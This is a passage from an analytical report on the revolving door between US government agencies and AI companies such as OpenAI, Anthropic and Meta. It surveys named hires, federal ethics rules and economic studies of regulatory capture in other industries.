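| Digital-military-industrial complex | Military and intelligence officials trade places with executives | Fewer restrictions as military reliance grows | More military work over time | Limited, since each side needs the other | Military contracts survive |
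| "Frenemy" coalition (Common Wealth) | Executives advise governments of both parties | Penalties that leave the companies' power intact | Each side bargains for fees, shares or support | Frequent but limited | The terms change and the coalition lasts |
| Infrastructural dependence (Späth and Molinero Junior) | Expertise moves from agencies to suppliers | Agencies avoid rules that would disrupt their suppliers | Agencies renew with the same companies | Suppliers usually win | New officials inherit the same systems |
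| Reverse capture (ECAEF) | Companies hire people whom security officials trust | Orders and designations serve the government's aims | The government dictates the terms of use | Open when a company resists, and the state usually wins | New officials keep the powers but may use them differently |
| Pluralism | Companies and agencies hire from several camps | A mixture of wins and losses for the industry | Suppliers compete and sometimes lose | Common, with different winners | Policy changes with the party |

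## Records of who moved between government and AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, keeps a list of senior Biden officials who later took jobs in the AI industry. The group's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 names on 3 August 2026. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100. A later version of the tracker, by Beaty (2026), is dated 16 September.

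The project's researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and who now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The search left out former officials who went to banks, law firms or universities. It probably also missed some who went to AI companies, so the count of 98 is best read as a minimum under the project's own definition.

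That wide definition covers chatbot developers, chipmakers, military AI suppliers, startups and hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres). It also covers lobbying groups, holding companies with an AI focus, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI, and consultancies with AI clients. In August the project counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all frontier developers, together accounted for 45 people, a little under half the total.

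Some of those 45 had dealt with matters close to their new employer's business. Katrina Mulligan held a senior Pentagon post on special operations and now heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. The connection is weaker in other cases. Two people at OpenAI gained useful knowledge at the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories, but that office paid chipmakers, not OpenAI. Steven Schram went from the State Department to a child safety project at Meta.

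The project wants the next Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, above all in AI policy and procurement. It covers Trump's officials in a separate series of profiles, so its work can't be used to compare the numbers from each party. But it accuses both parties. *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer's Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) describes powerful families, "regardless of party", who have ties to the companies that people are organising against.

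Republicans have used the same hires as evidence against Anthropic. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, in a post that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, repeated with approval. Some of them did go there. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. Kelly was also the first director of the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI, so hers is one of the clearest cases of someone moving from overseeing AI companies to working for one. By the project's count, though, OpenAI hired more Biden officials than Anthropic did. OpenAI is also the larger company, so the totals don't show which company was more eager to hire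 them.

These hires were a poor way for Anthropic to gain influence over the Trump administration. The Information reported that they had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. In June 2025 Anthropic nearly appointed a Republican as its head of government relations, but decided against it and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. The company may have been preparing for a future Democratic president, or it may have wanted people who already shared its views on safety and China.

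### Recruits from both parties in 2026

OpenAI's best-known recruit from the Trump administration is Dean Ball, who proposed the scheme for private certification of AI developers. Ball had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In July 2026 he began leading Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team that works on the risks of frontier AI and its effects on jobs, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. Dina links the timing of the hire to OpenAI's plans to list on the stock market.

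Ball gave other reasons for the move in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He called the frontier lab a new kind of institution that he wanted to help shape, and said OpenAI had made many of the key breakthroughs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would benefit from having Ball test its thinking. Ball had argued in print for protecting certified developers from some lawsuits a year before he took the job, so the job didn't cause him to hold that view, although OpenAI may have hired him partly because of it.

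Dan Driscoll resigned as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, and on 2 November OpenAI made him its senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He had pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, which helps any company that sells commercial products. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*) that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government. Driscoll said he wanted to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly.

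But Driscoll left after reported clashes with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, so he may have little influence at Hegseth's Pentagon. His knowledge of how the Army buys things is still useful, whoever runs the Army. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, could also have knowledge that stays useful whoever is in charge. He joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and OpenAI cited his cybersecurity experience.

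Anthropic's main Republican appointment came in February 2026, when Chris Liddell joined its board. Liddell had been a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and before that an executive at Microsoft and General Motors. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record in technology and governance. Within weeks the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so if the appointment was meant to improve relations with the government, it did little at first. When relations improved in April, The Daily Beast speculated that the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, might have helped, but officials also wanted to know about Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos.

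OpenAI recruited Democrats in the same year. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, had been chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom of California and an adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She spent more than four years at a law firm between working for Newsom and joining OpenAI. OpenAI picked Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, for state policy in the Northeast. She had worked on Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and then for Amazon in New York. OpenAI picked Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican from Meta, for the Southeast. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports both appointments.

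A company that matches its staff to the politics of each region evidently expects party ties to matter. Before the November elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals since August for a Washington in which Democrats would probably control the House, and that Meta was strengthening its own ties with Democrats. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes an industry that was welcome at the White House but preparing for a Democratic Congress.

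The most unusual case is Paul Christiano, who in September 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, without leaving the government. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models at the AI Safety Institute and CAISI, where he remains a senior technical adviser. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all government matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

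Christiano's appointment worried people who think AI companies are recruiting officials to influence regulation, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). The article also reports that he had belonged to the body that oversees Anthropic and left it when he entered government in 2024. His ties to both rivals make it hard to call him either company's agent. His seat on the foundation's safety committee also gives him influence over OpenAI's practices, whereas the critics fear companies' influence over regulation. His dual roles still raise the usual concern, because CAISI tests OpenAI, which his foundation controls and partly owns.

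Set against the definition of the revolving door, some of these moves count and others don't.

| Person | Government post | Company post | Did the government post bear on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the AI Safety Institute | Anthropic staff | Yes, the institute tested frontier models |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official under Biden | Head of OpenAI's national security partnerships | Yes, the Pentagon buys AI |
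| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser under Trump | Head of an OpenAI policy team | Yes, he helped write national AI policy |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army under Trump | OpenAI counsellor | Yes, as a potential buyer |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency | OpenAI board | Probably, as a potential buyer |
| Paul Christiano | Senior adviser at CAISI | OpenAI Foundation board | Yes, and he still holds the post |
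| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic board | No, Anthropic dates only from 2021 |
| Ann O'Leary | Chief of staff to California's governor | OpenAI vice president | Barely, since it was a state post years earlier |
| Jessica Schumer | Staff of Obama's economic council | OpenAI state policy | No, her family tie is what critics object to |

Both parties appear among the yeses and the noes. The strong cases concern testing, purchasing and national policy. Most involve moves to OpenAI, but a list of publicised appointments overrepresents companies that publicise more of their appointments.

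### Technology executives in government

People also moved from companies into government roles, starting well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The other 14 commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the government to raise its annual spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion by 2026.

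The commission could only make recommendations, and Congress had asked for expert advice on a technology that these companies led. But it could still shape Congress's agenda. Executives whose companies sold cloud computing and AI helped tell Congress that the country had too little of both, at a time when few legislators had settled views. Schmidt was investing in AI companies while he served. The commission also tried to keep its meetings and records private until a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, won court rulings against it. None of this shows that the commissioners were wrong about China or research spending, and a panel without conflicts of interest might have given much the same advice.

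After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt continued its work through a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he co-founded and chairs. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) describes the industry's presence at the time of the group's AI exhibition in Washington.

Under Trump, investors and executives took posts with direct access to the president. Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his AI and crypto adviser. Sriram Krishnan, a former Twitter executive and Andreessen Horowitz partner, became senior policy adviser on AI. NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) reports that he had also advised Elon Musk on buying Twitter. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta.

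Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary staff member who may work up to 130 days a year and can keep private jobs and income. He left in March 2026 after using up his days, which were not consecutive, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

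The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit an industry in which he had extensive investments. Sacks has denied using his post to enrich himself. He had invested in technology for years and publicly argued for light regulation, so his decisions could have followed from his opinions, his holdings or both. A decision in which his opinions conflicted with his financial interests would be better evidence of his motives.

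Officials who have worked in the tech industry don't always side with it. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex" and said no private company should dictate the military's options. The technologists also didn't keep control of policy for long. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Sacks was stepping back, Krishnan was about to leave, and influence was passing to others, above all the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

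### The appointment that collapsed

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost a government job because of his background at an AI company. The Commerce Department had chosen him to direct CAISI, but then gave the post to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said it changed its mind while Burns was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

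Sources told Duncan, of the Washington Post, that the White House pushed Burns out after four days in the job. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House did so because it had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started and who made the decision. The department didn't give Anthropic as the reason, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the Post's explanation plausible.

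If AI companies could place their people in the agency that tests them, this appointment should have survived. A supporter of the capture theory can reply that the White House objected to one company, not the industry, since it had welcomed Sacks and Krishnan. That is fair, but it changes the claim from capture by the industry to favouritism within it. The episode also shows how hard CAISI is to staff, because few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them. Fall resigned about three months later.

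### Fellows paid by a foundation

People also enter government through fellowships funded by philanthropy. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was financing AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so largely through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains and places the fellows. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

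Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, worried that experts with this funding would push for licences that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could obtain. This is the bootleggers-and-Baptists pattern, in which moral advocates and businesses that would profit support the same regulation. The foundation may be one of the moral advocates, but it also has a financial link to the business side. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that its funders have no part in choosing or placing fellows. Congress hasn't enacted the licensing framework Raji feared, which is evidence against the idea that the network controlled policy, but the network could still have shaped which risks people talked about.

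Jason Matheny, a former member of Schmidt's commission and the founder of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The Washington Examiner obtained records of the hire under the Freedom of Information Act for its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

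CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, argued more generally in 2024 that such fellows raised reasonable concerns about policy being made for their funders, and that large AI companies were using them to pursue an anti-competitive agenda.

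The documents and the order of events weaken parts of this story. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. CSET researchers were recommending export controls on chip technology in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so the policy can't have begun as a favour to the company. The Examiner itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them.

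Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also said that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner asked Matheny for comment through RAND, the research organisation he now leads, and printed no reply. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

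The remaining charge is that one foundation paid for much of the early research on AI and security, and so had a large effect on who counted as an expert when the government sought experts. That is real power, but it belongs to a donor with strong beliefs about AI risk, and only indirectly to a company.

### What share of officials is 98?

Whether 98 former officials is a large number depends on how many officials left government and where the others went. The tracker doesn't give a total for comparison, but the size of the government provides a rough one. A president fills about 4,000 political positions, including around 1,500 for confidential assistants and other junior appointees, which leaves about 2,500 more senior ones. The project also counts senior career officials, and the career Senior Executive Service adds roughly 8,000 people.

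| Possible comparison group | Approximate size | 98 as a share | The 45 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior political positions | 2,500 | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| All political positions | 4,000 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| All political positions plus career senior executives | 12,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These figures count positions, but more people than that served over four years. If half of the 4,000 political positions changed hands once, 6,000 people would have held them, and 98 would be 1.6%. But if the project found only half of the people who fit its definition, the true shares would be twice as high. On any of these assumptions, most former Biden officials went somewhere else.

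The share of officials who joined the industry can be small overall but much higher in the offices that matter most. If, hypothetically, 200 Biden officials worked mainly on AI, chips and the military use of software, and 60 of the 98 came from that group, then 30% of the officials who knew the subject best would have joined the industry, even though the overall share stayed near 2%. A future president looking for experienced staff would find the 30% more worrying. Calculating the real figure would require listing everyone who held such a post and tracing each person's next job, including unremarkable ones.

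OpenAI's 22 looks modest beside the figures for large defence contractors and Google. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 14 large defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and procurement officials from the Pentagon in 2019, an average of about 123 each. The Intercept, a news site, reported in 2016 that nearly 250 people had moved between Google and government, in either direction, during the Obama administration.

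The comparison is loose because the GAO included procurement staff below the rank that the Revolving Door Project counts, and The Intercept's figure covers two presidential terms. The AI companies are also younger and smaller. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, has more than 100,000 employees, while OpenAI has several thousand, so former officials could make up a larger share of OpenAI's staff. We can't tell from the raw totals whether AI companies hire officials unusually often.

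### Scarce skills, lost jobs or bought influence

Almost any theory would predict much of the hiring in 2025. Political appointees normally leave when the other party wins the White House, so thousands of Democrats needed work just as AI companies were growing quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration also sent about 160 non-political staff at the National Security Council back to their home agencies. They still had jobs, but many other civil servants lost theirs in that year's cuts.

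The Revolving Door Project accepts that dismissals pushed some officials out, but argues that because the private sector is bigger than AI, choosing a job that helps an AI company gain political power is revealing. This argument would be more persuasive if few people with the same skills made that choice. A specialist in chip controls has fewer suitable employers than a lawyer does, and an AI company may be the obvious one.

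Expertise is also difficult to separate from access. Someone hired for knowing how the Pentagon writes software contracts usually also knows the people who sign them. OpenAI has also hired lobbying and policy staff from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). These hires suggest that it wants people skilled in dealing with governments, wherever it can find them. But lobbying skill is less innocuous than the technical expertise that companies like to mention.

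The duties of a new job help show why a former official was hired. A former official who tests models is probably there for technical reasons, while one who manages relations with a former agency is there at least partly for access. Family ties and a lack of background in the subject are also clues. *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026), from the Revolving Door Project, profiles Jay Carney, Obama's former press secretary, who went to Amazon and is now a partner at the venture capital firm SV Angel. Carney's background is in communications and politics, so he probably didn't get these jobs for rare knowledge of AI.

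The most telling evidence would be how officials treated a company before they joined it. If companies use jobs to buy influence, officials who later joined a company should have treated it better than colleagues in the same office who went elsewhere, whereas ordinary hiring would produce no such difference. Testing this would require matching records of individual decisions, such as contract terms, test results and licence approvals, to officials' later careers. The comparison would also have to account for what officials believed before they took office, because a company could simply hire those who had agreed with it all along.

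### What the ethics rules allow

Federal law rarely stops officials from joining an AI company and mostly limits what they may do there. Former officials may never represent their new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, licence or investigation, in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year of service. Senior officials may not lobby their former department on any subject for one year, and cabinet secretaries and a few others face a wider ban of two years.

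The permanent ban covers disputes and deals between named parties, so it has little effect on people who wrote general policy. Ball's work on the AI Action Plan, which addressed the whole industry, wouldn't trigger it. The bans also allow most behind-the-scenes advice. OpenAI says that Driscoll will help its teams understand what national security institutions need, and he can do that without contacting the Army. A stricter 2017 law bars the most senior Pentagon officials from lobbying on defence matters, or preparing other people's lobbying, for one or two years.

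One rule restricts employment itself, barring officials who played certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year. Officials looking for a job must also stay out of decisions that would affect a prospective employer, and senior officials must report any negotiations within three business days. The date Driscoll's talks with OpenAI began therefore matters more than the two months between his jobs.

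Presidents can add to these rules. Biden made his appointees promise to stay away from their former agencies for two years instead of one, and not to lobby the administration. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office.

A separate law makes it a crime for people still in government to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of an organisation they serve as a director or employee. It applied to Sacks even though he was a temporary employee. But the government can waive it when it judges an interest too small to affect someone's work, and the White House gave Sacks waivers. Christiano's promise to recuse himself addresses the same law. Recusing himself only from OpenAI's tests would not have been enough, because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. The law also covers decisions aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, so he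 would probably have to stay out of work on any testing standard written for frontier developers.

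## What studies of other industries show a revolving door does

Lawmakers who restrict officials' later jobs assume that the prospect of a job can change how an official behaves. Economists have tested this assumption, which can't be tested with a list of hires alone, using records on patents, securities fraud, banking and defence. These records let them link officials' decisions to their later employers, or compare how a company fared before and after a hire.

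### Favours or a display of skill

The prospect of a job could make an official either more lenient or tougher. An official might go easy on a company to improve the chance of working there. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, whereas an official hoping for a job can just observe whom the industry tends to hire. Ordinary anti-corruption measures, such as whistleblower protection, then achieve little because there is no agreement to expose.

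The other possibility is that employers want people who know the rules and can win difficult cases. Employers can't observe ability directly, so they judge officials by their record, which gives an ambitious official a reason to enforce the rules strictly. The economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled this mechanism in 1995. If it is the stronger of the two, a ban on later employment would weaken enforcement.

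### How officials treat future employers

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office distributes applications almost at random within each specialised unit, so examiners can't choose easy ones from a firm they like. Supervisors must approve decisions but rarely check them closely.

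Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower estimate compares each examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, and adjusts for differences in how often firms succeed. If an examiner approved 65 of every 100 applications from other firms, the lower estimate implies about 73 approvals per 100 for the future employer. This difference can't be explained by lenient examiners being more employable in general, because it appears within each examiner's own decisions.

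Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them, if those firms had offices in the ZIP code where the examiner eventually found work. Admiring a firm's work and later applying for a job there would not by itself explain this. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that weaker applications got through. Tabakovic and Wollmann consider this consistent with capture, but they don't conclude that the government should ban such moves, because the hope of a better job may also attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

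Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, mostly points the other way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

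In cases involving damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more than their colleagues did, but they were no more or less likely to secure criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was stronger among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. A move from the median to the 75th percentile of this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, and with criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive each being about 7% more likely. These firms have the most use for SEC experience, so the result fits the idea that lawyers enforce the law aggressively to show future employers their skill. There was also some evidence of favours, as enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, or when their future firm already employed many former SEC staff.

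The data cover only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. Dropping an investigation would be a much bigger favour than accepting lower damages, but the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but did not sue. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but doubted that any single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

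The two agencies' results may differ because the firms that hire their former staff want different things. A patent law firm benefits when its client gets a patent, but a firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't lose when the SEC is aggressive and may gain clients.

Bank regulators seem closer to the SEC lawyers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 career histories of current and former regulators from a professional networking site. More regulators moved to the private sector at times and in states where enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. The public would then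 suffer from needlessly complicated rules rather than lax enforcement. But the study compares overall flows of workers with overall enforcement, so it can't rule out favours to particular banks, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge.

Some limits on employment after government apply only to federal officials paid above a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold, mainly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Officials who keep their pay down to avoid a restriction evidently value the option to leave, but that doesn't mean they grant favours to improve their job prospects.

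### What companies gain after a hire

Former officials bring contacts as well as expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by following lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator leaves office, the former aide loses a contact in power but keeps the same skills. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, and by more if the senator was senior. The fall was immediate, so a gradual decline in the lobbyists' own abilities is an unlikely cause. *The Power of K Street*, which reports an earlier version of these estimates, puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and finds that it lasted at least three years.

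This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show what the access achieved, because the outcome measured is lobbyists' revenue, not votes or laws.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared the value of contacts and expertise in federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008. They treated a campaign donation as a sign that a lobbyist knew a politician, and lobbying on a narrow range of issues as a sign of expertise. Lobbyists tended to follow politicians they knew to new issues. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, a health lobbyist who knew them became more likely to work on defence.

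Expertise also mattered. About 26% of the specialists connected to a typical politician came from the opposing party, compared with 17% of the non-specialists, which suggests that politicians cross party lines when they want information. Clients paid 8% to 10% more for a piece of lobbying if the team had a relevant contact, and 3% to 5% more if it had a relevant specialist.

Lobbyists associated with a party also earned more when that party was in power. This is some evidence against a uniparty, because contacts in the losing party should keep more of their value if Republicans and Democrats make the same decisions. The evidence is only modest, since even then clients would need access to whoever holds office.

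Share prices suggest what investors think government ties are worth. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) examines Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointments from the presidency of George H. W. Bush to that of Barack Obama. When the government announced the appointment of someone with ties to a listed company, the company's shares rose about 0.8% more that day than the market's movement would predict. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $800 million. The rise was larger for top posts and for more surprising appointments. Shares also rose by about 0.8% when companies hired former Pentagon officials, but the statistical evidence was weaker. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports a similar rise of 0.6% when financial companies hired former regulators.

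A company that hires an official gains knowledge as well as contacts, so investors may be valuing either. A company that loses an executive to the Pentagon gains no expertise, so expected favours are a likelier explanation for a rise in its share price. Even then, investors may simply expect the appointee to favour the kind of weapon the company makes, and they can be wrong. Luechinger and Moser also cite contrary evidence from Fisman and colleagues, who found that the share prices of companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney did not react significantly to important news about him.

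The most useful recent study for AI is Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), which matched the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies to 187 federal agencies. After a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74% to 87%. That chance starts low, since most companies sell nothing to most agencies. Appointing people who had left government earlier made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from current knowledge or contacts.

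There is less evidence that officials do favours for companies before joining them. Companies were 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before they appointed an official, which could suggest a deal. But the effect wasn't linked to the most powerful officials, who would have had the most to offer. A company might also hire someone to help carry out a contract it had just won. Corruption does occur. Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official, went to prison after inflating the price of an aircraft deal with Boeing, which then employed her. Emery and Faccio conclude that knowledge is generally a better explanation than favours.

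The knowledge was expensive for taxpayers. After appointing a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so these companies were probably not just taking on more complicated work.

### Officials who come from industry

Old loyalties may influence officials even when they have nothing to gain. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* summarises a 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee of SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. A reviewer who used to work for the accounting firm Deloitte was less likely to catch an error if Deloitte had audited the company. The reviewers had no financial stake, and the bias faded as they gained experience at the SEC. However, deHaan and colleagues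 found no systematic difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

If the finding about reviewers holds for AI, the government should be most careful with people who recently left an AI company. It should also look beyond their former employer, because a tester from Anthropic might be too trusting of a safety method that Anthropic developed, even when another company uses it.

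### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these studies focuses on AI companies, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) warns that the effects vary by agency. AI policy differs from patents and securities law in ways that affect both mechanisms.

The federal government has few binding rules for frontier models, so officials have few chances to build a reputation by enforcing them. An SEC lawyer can point to damages won in open court, but a CAISI tester can't fine anyone, and a developer may have good reason to keep test results private. Testers can still impress employers by finding a dangerous capability that others missed, but the public would have trouble seeing whether they were tough on developers. The lack of settled rules also gives officials more discretion, and therefore more favours to give. The Commerce Department used such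 discretion in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

AI officials also have fewer potential employers than SEC lawyers, who could choose among many law firms, none of which was the defendant. Former AI officials often join the companies that the government tests or buys from, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ almost half of the people on the Revolving Door Project's list. An official who offends one of them gives up a large part of the job market. But these companies are rivals, so a decision that hurts OpenAI could please Anthropic. An official would therefore take less of a career risk by favouring the whole industry, for example by weakening safety testing for everyone, than by favouring one company.

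Scarce expertise probably weakens regulators' incentive to do companies favours, because people who can test frontier models will find well-paid work whether or not they have been lenient. It also makes these people harder to keep. Even in banking, the share of new regulators who stayed at least three years fell from 88% of those who started in 1988 to 64% of those who started two decades later, and the most educated left soonest. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports an estimate by Kalmenovitz and colleagues that tighter limits on later jobs would reduce the supply of workers across the whole government by only 0.14%. The loss could be much larger in a small office whose staff can all get offers from AI companies.

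The Pentagon buys AI and can designate a supplier a security risk, so its officials could help a company by awarding it a contract or by choosing not to designate it a risk. Emery and Faccio's findings cover contracts and probably apply well to AI companies, because these companies sell to many of the same agencies under similar purchasing rules. The findings are a reason to watch OpenAI's Army contracts, especially their prices, now that the company employs a former Secretary of the Army. No study has measured how often officials decide not to punish a company they hope to join.

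The findings on lobbying should carry over too, since AI companies lobby the same Congress as other industries. Those findings imply that the contacts of former Biden officials would be worth much more under a Democratic president. The patent findings apply best where officials decide many similar applications, as they do with export licences for chips. The SEC findings apply least until there are federal AI rules to enforce.

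### Data that would settle more

Researchers could repeat most of these studies for AI if they had the right records.

| Study to repeat | What it would examine in AI | Records needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Export licences for advanced chips | Each application, the officials who handled it, the decision and the officials' later jobs | The government keeps licence applications confidential |
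| deHaan and colleagues | CAISI's tests of frontier models | The testers' names, what they found and what they recommended | Few tests, and many unpublished results |
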